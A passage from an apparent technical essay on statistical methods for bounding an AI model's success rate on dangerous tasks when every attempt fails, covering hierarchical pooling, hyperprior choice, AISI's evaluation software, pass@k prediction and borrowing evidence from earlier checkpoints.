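(μ, σ) ~ hyperprior

Here logit(p) is ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 at a success rate of 50%, −4.6 at 1% and −6.9 at 0.1%. The parameter μ is the log-odds of success at a typical task, and σ is the spread between tasks. Predictors such as difficulty can be added as extra terms in the second line. The two versions differ most at success rates near zero. A beta distribution with parameter a below 1 has a peak at a rate of zero, while the logit-normal density always falls toward zero as the rate approaches zero.

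### How one task's failures lower the bound on another

Results on other tasks affect the estimate for task i only because a and b are unknown. Failures at nine tasks make populations with low success rates more probable, which changes the prior for the tenth. If the evaluator knew a and b, the population would be an ordinary prior for task i, and the posterior would be Beta(a + s_i, b + n_i − s_i) regardless of the other results.

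Tak and Morris (2015), in *Data-dependent Posterior Propriety of Bayesian Beta-Binomial-Logit Model*, write the average of a task's posterior, for a given population, as

(1 − B) × (s/n) + B × m, where B = r/(r + n).

B is the shrinkage factor, the share of the estimate that comes from the population instead of the task's own record. With twenty attempts, B is 83% when r = 100 and 33% when r = 10.

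Suppose, for example, that the evaluator considers only two possible populations, equally likely at the start: Beta(1, 99), with an average success rate of 1%, and Beta(1, 9), with an average of 10%. Under a Beta(1, b) population, the chance that a task produces n failures in n attempts is b/(b + n). For twenty attempts, this is 99/119, or 83%, in the first population and 9/29, or 31%, in the second. Each task with twenty failures therefore multiplies the odds in favour of Beta(1, 99) by 2.68, and ten such tasks multiply them by about 19,000.

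| Tasks with 20 failures each | Odds for Beta(1, 99) over Beta(1, 9) | 95% upper bound, tested task | 95% upper bound, new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | – | 22.6% |
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 5.7% | 17.1% |
| 2 | 7.2 to 1 | 3.7% | 9.5% |
| 3 | 19 to 1 | 2.9% | 4.0% |
| 5 | 138 to 1 | 2.5% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 19,000 to 1 | 2.5% | 3.0% |

With no pooling and a uniform prior, the bound on a tested task was 13.3%. The hierarchical model lowers it to 2.5%. Part of this drop comes from the evaluator's assumption that neither candidate population has many tasks with high success rates. Under that assumption, a task's own twenty failures are enough to lower the bound to 5.7%. The results from the nine other tasks lower it the rest of the way.

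After about five tasks, the evaluator is nearly certain of Beta(1, 99), so further tasks hardly change the bound. Twenty failures at a task from that population give a bound of 2.5%. A thousand more failed tasks would leave the bound there, because the evaluator never considered a population with lower success rates. The evaluator also never considered a population in which most tasks are impossible and a few are easy.

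Pooling helps most on the new task, where the bound falls from 22.6% to 3.0% without any attempts at the task. That reduction is justified only if the new task belongs to the same population as the other ten.

For learning about the population, many tasks with a few attempts each are better than a few tasks with many. Milletarì and Kundu give the reason in a formula. If an evaluator tests M tasks, the variance of the average pass rate is

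(τ² + w)/M,

where τ² is the variance of the true rates between tasks and w is the average variance that comes from making only a limited number of attempts at each. More attempts per task reduce w but do nothing to τ², while more tasks reduce both parts. In the example, a single failed attempt at each of 200 tasks would favour Beta(1, 99) by about 190 million to 1, compared with 19,000 to 1 for the same number of failures spread over ten tasks. The bound on any one tested task would be slightly worse, at 3.0% instead of 2.5%, since each task would have only one failure of its own.

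### When every result is zero

The 2.5% in the example is less reliable than odds of 19,000 to 1 make it look. Suppose the evaluator adds a third candidate, Beta(1, 999), with an average rate of 0.1%, and then a fourth, Beta(1, 9999), with an average of 0.01%. All candidates start with equal odds.

| Candidate populations | 95% upper bound if all 200 attempts fail | 95% upper bound if another task has one success |
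|---|---|---|
| Averages of 10% and 1% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| The same, plus 0.1% | 1.0% | 2.1% |
| The same, plus 0.01% | 0.5% | 2.1% |

The data did not change between the rows, yet the bound in the middle column fell by a factor of five, to well below the 1.5% that complete pooling gives with a uniform prior. Two hundred failures favour the 0.1% population over the 1% one by only 5 to 1, and the 0.01% population over the 0.1% one by 1.2 to 1. Every very low population that the evaluator lists therefore gets a good share of the posterior, so the bound depends mainly on which populations are listed.

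One success anywhere in the 200 attempts removes most of this problem. In the right-hand column, the bound for a task with no successes of its own hardly depends on the list. A success is very improbable if the average rate is 0.01%, so the populations with the lowest average rates get little posterior weight.

The same thing happens in the full model. Under a beta population with average m, the probability that a task produces n failures is the product of

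(r(1 − m) + j)/(r + j)

for j from 0 to n − 1. As m falls to zero, every factor rises to 1, whatever r is. Tak and Morris show that the product always lies between (1 − m)^n and 1 − m. For ten tasks with twenty failures each, the likelihood therefore lies between (1 − m)^200 and (1 − m)^10. At an average rate of 0.1% it is somewhere between 82% and 99%, and no lower average can be more than about 1.2 times as likely.

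The lower limit corresponds to a population with very large r, which amounts to complete pooling, with 200 pieces of evidence. The upper limit corresponds to r near zero, where the model either always or never succeeds at any given task. A single failure then proves that a task is impossible for the model, and the other nineteen failures on that task add nothing, so the evaluator has only ten pieces of evidence.

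With a uniform hyperprior on the average m, complete pooling again gives a bound of 1.5% for tested and new tasks alike. The all-or-nothing population gives a bound of 0% for the tested tasks, but it leaves an 8.3% chance that the model always succeeds at a new task, so the 95% bound for a new task is 100%. We cannot tell from the failures which of these is closer to the truth. Under this hyperprior they favour the all-or-nothing pattern by up to 18 to 1, but only because that pattern makes an unbroken run of failures more probable when the average is high.

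#### Fitting by maximum likelihood

Some analysts avoid a hyperprior by choosing the values of a and b that make the data most probable, then using the fitted distribution as the prior for each task. This method, called empirical Bayes, works well when there are enough successes. When there are none, the data are most probable if every success rate is zero, so the fitted prior puts all its weight on zero and the upper bound is also zero.

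Software usually stops short of that. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) fits a shared beta prior to results on 57 problems, separately for each language model, and keeps the logarithms of a and b between −12 and 12, which is a reasonable numerical precaution. But if a language model had failed every attempt at all 57 problems, the fit would push a to its lower limit and b to its upper limit, and the optimizer's settings would then determine the average success rate, about 4 in 100 billion.

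Comparing statistical models by how well they predict results does not help either. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomized trial, compared novices who had a language model with novices who had only the internet on five laboratory tasks. The analysts fit statistical models with and without partial pooling across the tasks, then chose a pooled one by cross-validation, which scores each model on how well it predicts results left out of the fit. Cross-validation is a sensible way to choose when some attempts succeed and others fail, but if all of them fail, the model that predicts the lowest success rates scores best.

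#### Hyperpriors that leave no posterior

Analysts who want a neutral hyperprior sometimes spread its weight evenly over an infinite range. This makes it improper, meaning that its total weight is infinite. Bayes' rule can still produce a valid posterior if the data rule out enough of the range. But failures can't rule out the lowest success rates, so the posterior can also have infinite total weight, in which case no bound exists.

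A flat hyperprior on the log-odds of the population average is a common example. It gives the range from 0.1% to 1% about the same weight as the range from 0.01% to 0.1%, and about the same weight again to each tenfold range below that, without end. This is the Haldane prior applied to the population average instead of a single task. The evaluator in the example would get the same hyperprior by adding lower and lower candidate populations forever.

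Tak and Morris worked out exactly when the beta-binomial model has a valid posterior. Their conditions for a model without predictors are below. A distribution is "proper" if its total weight is finite, and a task is "mixed" if it has both successes and failures.

| Hyperprior on the average | Hyperprior on r | Every attempt failed | At least one mixed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proper | Proper | Valid | Valid |
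| Flat on log-odds | Proper | No valid posterior | Valid |
| Proper | Proportional to 1/r^(u + 1), with u > 0 | No valid posterior | Valid if at least u + 1 tasks are mixed |
| Flat on log-odds | Proportional to 1/r^(u + 1), with u > 0 | No valid posterior | Valid if at least u + 1 tasks are mixed |

They illustrate this with two bent coins, each tossed twice. With a flat hyperprior on the log-odds and a proper one on r, the posterior is valid unless all four tosses land the same way. With a hyperprior proportional to 1/r², it is valid only if each coin lands heads once and tails once.

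These mistakes are easy to make. According to Tak and Morris, two published analyses used a hyperprior proportional to 1/r, which never gives a valid posterior. A third paper wrongly stated that its posterior was always valid. *Bayesian Data Analysis*, a standard textbook, recommended a hyperprior proportional to 1/r^1.5 and said that one mixed group was enough for a valid posterior, when it takes two.

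If every attempt has failed, a flat hyperprior gives an improper posterior even when the model includes predictors such as task difficulty. Tak and Morris leave open what happens in general when the model has predictors and no task has both successes and failures, but their lower limit on the likelihood is enough to prove the result when every attempt has failed. In an infinitely large region of parameter values, every task's expected success rate is below 50% and the likelihood never drops below a fixed positive number, so the likelihood's integral under a flat hyperprior is infinite.

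The safe choice is a proper hyperprior on both the average and the spread, because it guarantees a valid posterior. The bound still depends heavily on which proper hyperprior the evaluator picks, so an evaluator who reports a pooled bound from all-failure data should state the hyperprior and show the bound under several others.

### The AI Security Institute's tools

AISI has published two software packages that apply hierarchical models to AI evaluations. The first is HiBayES. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, describe a regression in which each attempt succeeds with probability p and

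logit(p) = β0 + β1X1 + … + βkXk.

The X's describe the attempt, such as which language model made it, in which domain, and with how many reasoning steps. In the hierarchical version, the coefficients come from common populations. Repeated attempts belong to a test item, items to a subdomain, and subdomains to a domain. The hierarchical model shares information at each level, so a low score on one reasoning benchmark lowers the estimate for another.

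Luettgau and colleagues think the usual methods fail in three situations. The first is making a claim about overall performance, such as that a model has passed an 80% safety threshold, when the score is an average over parts with different numbers of samples. The second is comparing two models across domains such as reasoning, coding and cybersecurity, where separate analyses can exaggerate the differences. The third is claiming that a model does better with more reasoning steps, based on a few samples from tasks of varying difficulty. They also criticize fixed thresholds. If the threshold for concern is 25% correct answers, scores of 24.9% and 25.1% should still cause about the same concern, so they want decisions to be based on probabilities instead of single numbers.

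The HiBayES paper presents the method as especially useful when an evaluation has fewer than 20 data points. Data can be this scarce because a single task in some benchmarks costs hundreds of dollars to run. A 2026 follow-up, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, tested this by comparing four methods on two question-answering cases and one agent case. The hierarchical models gave less biased estimates in the question-answering cases and the most stable estimates in the agent case. Their estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than estimates from a cluster bootstrap, which measures uncertainty by resampling whole groups of results.

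Stable estimates are only partly reassuring for an inability argument, because a prior also makes estimates stable. An estimate that ignored the data would be perfectly stable. Even a small test usually contains some successes from which to learn about the population when the threshold is 25%, but it may contain none when the threshold is 1%.

The second package, optstop, decides when an evaluation has collected enough data. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, reports that it cut 57% to 97% of the planned attempts in nine test settings without changing the overall conclusions. It stops once the interval around the estimate is narrower than a width that the user chooses. For pass/fail tasks, it uses the logit-normal model with these default hyperpriors:

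μ ~ Normal(0, 1.5)

σ ~ Exponential(1)

The first hyperprior puts the typical success rate between 5% and 95% with about 95% probability, and gives a typical rate below 1% a probability of about 0.1%. This is a cautious starting point for an inability argument because the observed failures have to outweigh it. The user can move the centre of this hyperprior to match earlier results. Centring it on a success rate of 1% would raise the probability of a typical rate below 1% from about 0.1% to 50% before any testing.

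The package also limits each item's log-odds to between −6 and 6 to keep the computation stable, so neither an item's rate nor the average can fall below about 0.25%. An evaluator can't use this model to show that a rate is below 0.1%, no matter how many attempts fail.

#### How often the intervals were right

Pilditch compared the logit-normal and beta-binomial models in a simulation. The data came from beta populations with r = 10, with ten attempts at each of 20, 50 or 100 items. Pilditch repeated each setting 25 times and counted how often an interval with 94% posterior probability contained the true average. For true averages between 10% and 90%, the interval contained the true average about 80% of the time with either model. For averages of 5% and 95%, it did so 78% of the time.

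Pilditch attributes the gap to limited data, variation between items and the indirect way the population average is estimated. The last of these may explain nearly all of it. The interval in optstop describes the average rate over the tested items, but the simulation compared it with the average over the whole population. With r = 10 and ten attempts per item, the random choice of items adds exactly as much variance as random variation in the attempts. An interval that allows only for variation in the attempts should contain the population average about 82% of the time. For these settings, it should also be about 7 percentage points wide on average, which is the width Pilditch reports.

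If this is right, the intervals are reasonable for the tested items but too narrow for claims about new tasks of the same kind. An evaluator can get a suitable bound for new tasks from the same model by drawing a new task's rate from the fitted population instead of averaging the tested tasks' rates.

When the true rate of every item was exactly 0% or exactly 100%, none of the intervals contained it. This is less serious than it sounds, because the logit-normal model can't produce a rate of zero, so its interval must lie above zero, which is the cautious side for an upper bound. The intervals in these settings were about one percentage point wide.

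The beta-binomial model was also harder to sample from reliably at these extremes. Both models are fitted by drawing random samples from the posterior, and the beta-binomial produced 9,206 times as many of the numerical errors that signal unreliable sampling as the logit-normal did. In the middle range it produced 120 times as many. Because the two models' estimates were otherwise very similar, Pilditch chose the logit-normal for its reliability.

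#### Extra caution near zero

A rule that stops testing when the interval is narrow can miss rare successes, because a run of failures narrows the interval and may end testing before the first success. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target. With the default target of 5 percentage points, the actual interval must be narrower than 1 point before testing stops.

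Pilditch tested this on simulated data with 200 items and a true success rate of 0.65%. Without the extra caution, the program stopped after 120 attempts and estimated a rate of 2.7%, about four times the true rate. With it, the program continued to 910 attempts and estimated 0.8%. Multiplying the width by ten or fifty used up most of the 2,000 available attempts and improved the estimate only slightly.

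In that test, however, the extra caution applied to any estimate below 10%. An estimate of 2.7% is above the package's default threshold of 1%, so the default settings might have let the program stop early here as well. An evaluator looking for rare successes should probably raise the threshold.

### Populations fitted to repeated attempts

The largest body of evidence on how well fitted populations work comes from research on pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts. Researchers use a few attempts to predict the results of thousands.

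In *Efficient Prediction of Pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) fit a beta-binomial model by maximum likelihood to the number of successes on each problem. They then averaged 1 − (1 − p)^k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, over the fitted distribution of success rates p. They tested this method on competition programming, high-school competition mathematics, and AdvBench, a set of harmful requests for testing whether people can get around a model's safeguards. Each problem had 10,000 recorded attempts, so they could fit the model to a small sample and check its predictions against the rest.

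For some language models, the squared error was less than a tenth of that of earlier methods. One of those methods fits a straight line to the logarithms of pass@k and k, and it sometimes predicted success rates above 100%. Another fits a beta distribution to success rates sorted into bins. Its predictions for large k were consistently too low, which is dangerous in a safety assessment because it understates what the model can do.

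Kazdan and colleagues also change how the attempts are spread. They give each new attempt to the problem with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties by picking the one with the fewest attempts. They illustrate the benefit with 100 simulated problems, half with a success rate of 30% and half impossible. If every problem gets the same few attempts, the fitted population doesn't separate impossible problems from hard ones, and it predicts too many successes over 1,000 attempts. Moving attempts to the problems without a success corrects this much faster. When no problem has had a success, though, the rule spreads the attempts evenly.

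*Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) also uses partial pooling, but it gives each question its own expected success rate, so the questions no longer need to be exchangeable. A separate model predicts that rate, and a beta distribution around the prediction describes the remaining variation. The paper fits the distribution on 1,400 questions, with ten samples for each question and configuration, and tests it on 1,387 others.

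A beta population may fit badly if a model has no chance of solving many of the tasks. A zero-inflated population instead gives a share of the tasks a success rate of exactly zero and draws the other rates from a beta distribution. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) offers this as an option. In *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors*, Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues compared priors on three sets of programming problems and found zero inflation particularly informative where many tasks had success rates near zero.

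For an inability argument, zero inflation has the same weakness as a lump of probability at zero for a single task. Successes at some tasks help to estimate the beta part, and so roughly how many tasks should have failed every attempt by bad luck. If more tasks than that failed every attempt, the extra ones could be impossible, but they could equally have a success rate of one in ten thousand. If every attempt at every task fails, a maximum likelihood fit can put the share of impossible tasks at 100%.

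Testing more tasks does not fully resolve which of these cases holds. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that an evaluator who makes n attempts per task can learn only the first n moments of the population, which are the averages of p, p² and so on up to pⁿ, even with infinitely many tasks. These moments determine pass@k for k up to n, but generally not for larger k.

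Suppose a model attempts each task once and 1% of the attempts succeed. The model might have a 1% success rate on every task, which would make pass@100 63%, or it might always succeed on 1% of the tasks and never on the others, which would make pass@100 1%. Single attempts can't distinguish these two cases, however many tasks are tested. A fitted beta distribution gives a definite answer, but that answer comes from the distribution's assumed shape. Singh and Singh want reports to separate direct estimates from forecasts that depend on a statistical model.

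The example with ten tasks and 200 failures shows the same dependence. When the candidate averages are 10% and 1%, the fitted model predicts a 46% chance of at least one success in the next hundred attempts at a tested task. Adding the two lower candidates reduces that chance to 8%.

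## Borrowing from earlier checkpoints and related models

A hierarchical model can pool evidence across AI models as well as across tasks. Suppose a new checkpoint has failed 20 attempts at a task that its predecessor failed 200 times. Using the old attempts requires no new runs, and counting them at full weight would lower the upper bound on the new checkpoint's success rate from 13.3% to 1.3%. The main methods for borrowing evidence this way come from medical statisticians, who have argued for decades about when results from earlier patients may count in a new trial.

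### Which results may count

FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guidance from the US drug regulator, advises checking whether an earlier trial studied the same kind of patients, treatment and outcome before borrowing from it, and whether it measured the outcome in the same way. It also advises checking how old the data are and whether standard care has changed since. FDA prefers records of individual patients to published averages, and it wants companies to set rules in advance for which studies to include, so that they can't pick the most favourable ones.

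In a capability test, the old checkpoint should have attempted the same tasks under the same setup as the new model, or its failures may reflect weaker prompts or tools. Results on another developer's model often won't meet this requirement, because someone else probably ran the tests with different tools. A developer may also have dozens of old checkpoints to choose from, and its choice could bias the estimate.

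Even with identical setups, borrowing requires the two models to be exchangeable. FDA's test is whether seeing the results without labels would help anyone guess which group each came from. Checkpoints fail this test because most people would guess that a checkpoint that succeeds 3% of the time is later than one that succeeds 0.1% of the time. FDA gives a similar example of a cancer drug that targets a particular molecule, which should work better in patients whose tumours have that molecule. *Using Bayesian statistics in confirmatory clinical trials in the regulatory setting* raises the problem for medical devices, whose results can vary substantially from one generation to the next.

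Later models are usually stronger, so failures by an older model tend to make evaluators underestimate a newer one, which is a dangerous error. Suppose the evaluator knows only that the new checkpoint is at least as capable as the old one. If the new checkpoint's success rate is p, its own twenty failures have probability (1 − p)^20. The old checkpoint's success rate might have been zero, which would have made its 200 failures certain whatever the value of p. The frequentist upper bound on p therefore stays at 13.9%, as if nobody had tested the old checkpoint. A Bayesian calculation that treats all pairs of rates consistent with this ordering as equally likely gives 13.7%.

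The old model's failures are far more useful if it is at least as capable as the new one. All 220 attempts then fail with probability at most (1 − p)^220, and the bound drops to 1.4%. So if a large model is stronger at this task than its smaller sibling, its failures can count in full toward a bound on the sibling, but not vice versa. Another developer's model could be stronger or weaker, and the evaluator would need evidence from similar tasks to tell which.

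### Counting an old attempt as a fraction of a new one

To get anything from a weaker model's failures, the evaluator has to assume some limit on how much the new one has improved. The power prior does this indirectly. Ibrahim and Chen proposed it in 2000, according to *From priors to performance* (2026). It raises the probability of the old data to a power w between 0 and 1:

prior for p ∝ (probability of the old data given p)^w × starting prior

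With n₀ old failures and a uniform starting prior, this gives a Beta(1, 1 + w·n₀) prior. Each old attempt counts as a fraction w of a new one. After n new failures,

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/(1 + n + w·n₀)).

When every attempt has failed, the weight corresponds to an assumption about how much the success rate has changed. If the new checkpoint's success rate is p, and this is c times the old rate, then the old failures have probability (1 − p/c)^n₀. For small p this is close to (1 − p)^(n₀/c), so n₀ old failures count as about n₀/c new ones, which is a weight of 1/c. Choosing a weight of one half is therefore roughly the same as assuming that the success rate has doubled.

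| Weight on each old attempt | Matching rise in success rate | What 200 old failures are worth | 95% upper bound after 20 new failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 200 | 1.3% |
| 0.5 | Twofold | 100 | 2.4% |
| 0.1 | Tenfold | 20 | 7.0% |
| 0.01 | Hundredfold | 2 | 12.2% |
| 0 | No limit | 0 | 13.3% |

Allowing for a doubling may not be enough, because success rates can rise much faster. On the Cooling Tower network, Claude Mythos Preview went from no successes to 3 in 10 attempts between two checkpoints tested about a month apart. If the earlier checkpoint's true rate had been 1%, that would be roughly a thirtyfold rise, and 200 failures by the earlier checkpoint would have provided only as much evidence about the later one as about seven of its own failures. Forecasting the rise from trends in capability is a separate problem.

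Full weight also means that the new test barely changes the bound, which is already 1.5% before the new checkpoint makes its first attempt and falls only to 1.3% after twenty failures. FDA warns of the same problem when companies use adult trials to support a drug for children. Without a discount, the adult results alone would often meet the criteria for success, and they could outweigh any result from the children's trial. FDA suggests reporting the prior's effective sample size, meaning the number of new patients it is worth, next to the size of the new trial. In the checkpoint example, those numbers are about 200 and 20 at full weight, and 100 and 20 at half weight.

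An evaluator borrowing from several old models can give each its own weight, such as 0.5 for the previous checkpoint and 0.1 for the one before it. *Posterior Quantification of Borrowing from Multiple Historical Control Data* (2026) describes a version by Banbeta and colleagues in which the weights come from a common distribution.

#### Learning the weight from the data

Nobody knows the right weight, so one option is to give w a prior and let the data update it. Statisticians call this the normalized power prior. *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022) shows that as the data grow, the weight goes to zero if the old and new results conflict, but does not converge to one if they agree. The paper proves this for normally distributed data, and the result holds approximately for counts of successes. Shen (2023) proved it for a broader class of regression models in *Optimal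 Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior*.

In the checkpoint example, suppose every weight w from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start. Twenty new failures raise the average weight only from 0.50 to 0.56, and the upper bound is 3.2%. That bound is fairly cautious, but the caution comes from the prior on w.

Another approach chooses the weight expected to predict best. *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss* (2026) finds that fully compatible old data should get full weight. An evaluator who treated two records as fully compatible because neither contains a success would then report a bound of 1.3%, the lowest in the table.

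### Mixing full borrowing with none

FDA separates static discounting, which borrows the same amount whatever the new data look like, from dynamic discounting, which borrows less when they disagree with the old. A power prior with a fixed weight is static. The robust mixture prior is a simple dynamic method, which *hdbayes* (2025), a paper on a statistical software package, credits to Schmidli and colleagues (2014):

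prior for p = γ × (prior from the old data) + (1 − γ) × (vague prior)

When there are several old studies, a hierarchical model fitted to them predicts the rate in a new study, and that prediction is the first part. The number γ is the starting probability that the old data apply. Bayes' rule then updates it according to how well each part predicted the new results.

*On fixed and uncertain mixture prior weights* (2023) describes a trial of the drug secukinumab that borrowed data on 179 placebo patients from eight earlier trials. A hierarchical model turned these data into a Beta(11, 32) prior, equivalent to only 43 patients. In the new trial, one of six placebo patients responded, close to what the prior predicted. If four had responded instead, the probability of that result would have been 4.3% under the prior from the old data and 14.3% under a uniform prior. If the two priors started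 with equal weights, the weight on the old data would appropriately rise to 70% after one response and fall to 23% after four.

For the checkpoints, the first part of the mixture is Beta(1, 201), from the old data, and the vague second part is uniform. The probability of twenty new failures is 201/221, or 91%, under the first part and 1/21, or 4.8%, under the second. With this 19 to 1 ratio, a mixture that starts with equal weights ends with 95% of its weight on full borrowing, and its upper bound is 1.8%. The half-weight power prior gives 2.4%, so the mixture is less cautious here despite its built-in protection.

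| Successes in 20 new attempts | Mixture's weight on the old data | Bound, equal mixture | Bound, half-weight power prior | Bound, no borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 1.8% | 2.4% | 13.3% |
| 1 | 63% | 15.7% | 3.9% | 20.7% |
| 2 | 13% | 26.3% | 5.1% | 27.1% |

The mixture's protection starts with the first success, which raises its bound to 15.7% even though the weight on the old data is still above its initial 50%. After two successes, the mixture gives the old data almost no weight. The half-weight power prior's bound barely changes in either case.

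With no successes, the new results don't conflict with the earlier ones, so the mixture keeps borrowing. But a checkpoint that has improved to a success rate of 5% still fails all twenty attempts 36% of the time, so the lack of conflict is only weak evidence that the success rate hasn't changed. The odds are 19 to 1 in favour of borrowing mostly because the uniform part of the prior gives twenty failures a very low probability, as it did when the alternative was a lump of probability at zero.

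A more realistic alternative is to assume that the new checkpoint has improved somewhat, with every rate up to 10% equally likely. This prior is less cautious than the uniform one when used alone, with a bound of 8.5% instead of 13.3%, but more cautious in an equal mixture with the old data, where the bound is 6.4% instead of 1.8%. The mixture's bound is higher because this prior gives twenty failures a probability of 42%, so observing them raises the weight on borrowing only to 68%.

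*Including historical control data in simultaneous inference for pre-clinical multi-arm studies* (2026) suggests treating the two parts of a mixture as competing models, one that borrows from the old data and one that ignores it. For a capability test, the model that ignores the old data should then be a plausible account of an improved checkpoint. *Bayesian leveraging of historical control data for a clinical trial* (2019) recommends a weakly informative prior for this part, meaning vague but not completely flat. This is sensible when some patients will respond and a conflict between old and new data would show, but the prior's exact shape matters much more when there are no successes.

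The bound also depends on the starting weight. With the uniform alternative, it is 4.6% when the old data start with 25% of the weight and 8.5% when they start with 10%. The equal mixture's 1.8% bound is also sensitive to the confidence level. After the twenty failures, the uniform part has 4.98% of the weight, just too little to determine a 95% bound. At the 99% level, the mixture's bound is 7.4%, compared with 2.1% for full borrowing.

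### Letting each model join or stand alone

When there are several related models, the evaluator may think that some belong together and others do not. Neuenschwander and colleagues designed the exchangeability–nonexchangeability model for this situation. They had in mind basket trials, which test one drug on several types of cancer that share a genetic feature. *A comparison of Bayesian information borrowing methods in basket trials* sets out the equations. For model k,

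s_k ~ Binomial(n_k, p_k)

logit(p_k) = δ_k M1_k + (1 − δ_k) M2_k

M1_k ~ Normal(μ, σ²)

M2_k ~ Normal(m_k, ν_k)

δ_k ~ Bernoulli(π_k)

The switch δ_k is 1 with probability π_k, in which case the model's log-odds of success come from the common population. Otherwise δ_k is 0 and the log-odds come from a separate prior centred on m_k, so no evidence is shared between this model and the others. Trial designers rarely know π_k, and the usual suggestion is to start every group at 0.5. *How to add baskets to an ongoing basket trial with information borrowing* notes that sharing within the common population approaches complete pooling as σ approaches zero.

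An evaluator could use this for a family of checkpoints and sibling models, and could set m_k higher for the newest one to allow for improvement. Unlike a vague prior, the separate prior then represents the specific worry that the newest model is more capable than the others.

If no model has had a success, though, the switches can favor borrowing even when the new model has improved. A population fitted to hundreds of old failures has very low success rates, so it predicts the new model's failures well, and those failures raise the probability that the new model belongs to it. Any rule that borrows less when old and new data conflict likewise offers little protection when both show zero successes, because the improvement the evaluator worries about may be too small to produce a success in twenty attempts. The evaluator has to base the discount on an argument about how much the new model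 could have improved.

### The cost in false conclusions

Suppose the evaluator claims that the success rate is below 5% whenever the 95% upper bound is below 5%, and the new checkpoint's true rate is exactly 5%. Without borrowing, the evaluator never makes this false claim after twenty attempts, since even twenty failures give a bound of 13.3%. With the equal mixture, the evaluator makes it only when all twenty attempts fail, which happens 36% of the time. With the half-weight power prior, the evaluator makes it when there is at most one success, which happens 74% of the time. With full borrowing, the evaluator makes it when there are up to five successes, which happens more than 99.9% of the time.

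A more sophisticated borrowing method can't avoid this. Kopp-Schneider, Calderazzo and Wiesenfarth (2019) proved in *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials* that in many standard settings, a test with a strict limit on false positives gains no power from old data. The old results are fixed, so a borrowing rule just determines which new results count as a positive finding, and the standard test is already the most powerful one for its false-positive rate. In the checkpoint example, even the strongest possible result, twenty failures, would occur 36% of the time if the true success rate were 5%. A rule that limits false announcements to 5% could therefore never allow an announcement, whatever old data it used.

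Some trial designers openly accept a higher risk of false positives in exchange for using earlier data. *Bayesian methods*, an article on sepsis trials, describes the planned analysis of the TIGRIS trial, which uses an earlier trial, EUPHRATES, to build a prior that favours the treatment. The article acknowledges that the chance of declaring a useless treatment beneficial will exceed the usual 5%. Requiring stronger evidence to lower that chance would cancel the gain from the prior.

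Regulators have moved toward allowing this, with conditions. According to Kopp-Schneider and colleagues, FDA's *Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Statistics in Medical Device Clinical Trials* (2010) already allowed a looser limit on false positives when a trial uses prior information. FDA's 2026 draft describes trials that need no such limit, if the company and FDA agree. The company can instead calculate how often a positive conclusion would be correct, averaged over a range of plausible priors, including pessimistic ones. It should also simulate what happens when the prior is wrong. The European position is less settled. The European Medicines Agency's *Concept Paper for the Development of a Reflection Paper* (2026) raises the question of which error measures would be acceptable when borrowing removes the usual control of false positives. The agency plans a final answer for June 2028.

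The FDA's alternative suits capability tests because it shows which fact the claim depends on. Suppose one new checkpoint in ten jumps to a success rate of 5% on this task, while the others stay near zero. Among new checkpoints that fail all twenty attempts, about 4% will have made the jump. If half of all new checkpoints jump, the figure is 26%. To tell which case applies, the evaluator needs a record of how often earlier checkpoints have jumped, because more failures on the old checkpoint would not help.

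### What a developer's track record can add

In *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2018) tried to use such a record directly to show that a software-based safety system, such as one that shuts down a nuclear reactor, will never fail. Their evidence includes earlier systems that the same company built in the same way and that ran for a long time without failing. A system that runs without failing corresponds here to an AI model that never succeeds at a dangerous task.

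Their model has three levels. Each system fails on a given demand with some fixed probability, which is drawn from a distribution that describes the company's development process. The quantity of interest is the share of systems produced by that process that are perfect, meaning their failure probability is exactly zero.

In a simplified example, every imperfect system fails once in a thousand demands on average. An assessor starts with a 5% probability that fewer than 90% of the systems a process makes are perfect, and a 10% probability that fewer than 99% are. If ten earlier systems each handle 10,000 demands without failing, the 5% probability falls to 2.1%. It is still 2.1% if each of the ten handles a million. With fifty systems at 10,000 demands each, it falls to 0.05%, with a twentieth as many total demands as ten systems at a million each.

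By the same logic, 200 failures by one old checkpoint are mostly evidence about that checkpoint and only weak evidence about its successors. In the all-or-nothing case, the 200 failures count as a single observation. With a uniform prior on the share of models that can do the task, the untested next checkpoint then has a one in three chance of being able to do it.

Zhao and colleagues then drop the simplification and ask the assessor for only a few beliefs. They use a form of conservative Bayesian inference to calculate the least favourable answer consistent with those beliefs. If the assessor states too few, a good record can increase the doubt. In one case, ten flawless earlier systems raise it from 5% to 5.7%. The flawless record rules out processes that make unreliable systems. In the worst case, the process it makes more likely produces systems that are all reliable, but slightly too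 few of them are perfect.

To get useful results, the assessor also needs a firm upper limit on the share of systems that are imperfect but would pass every test. With a limit of 0.95%, ten flawless systems lower the doubt from 5% to 2.1%, but with a limit of about 10%, they raise it to 5.2%. The AI equivalent is the share of models that can do the task but would fail every attempt in the test, and an evaluator who can't limit that share learns little from a clean track record.

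All of this requires the earlier systems and the new one to be independent draws from the same distribution. Zhao and colleagues think this claim could be convincing for a product line in which the same team uses the same methods under similar budgets and deadlines. They find it harder to believe for a broad group, such as all the systems built to one industry standard, because someone who looked closely would probably find systematic differences. They also doubt that many companies have fifty similar products.

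Successive AI models don't fit this premise well. Checkpoints from one training run are not independent, because each continues from the last. New generations are not draws from the same distribution, because developers change the data, computing power and training methods to make the next model more capable. The two checkpoints at Cooling Tower break the premise because anyone could have guessed beforehand which would do better. Their different results alone would not break it, since two draws from one distribution can differ.

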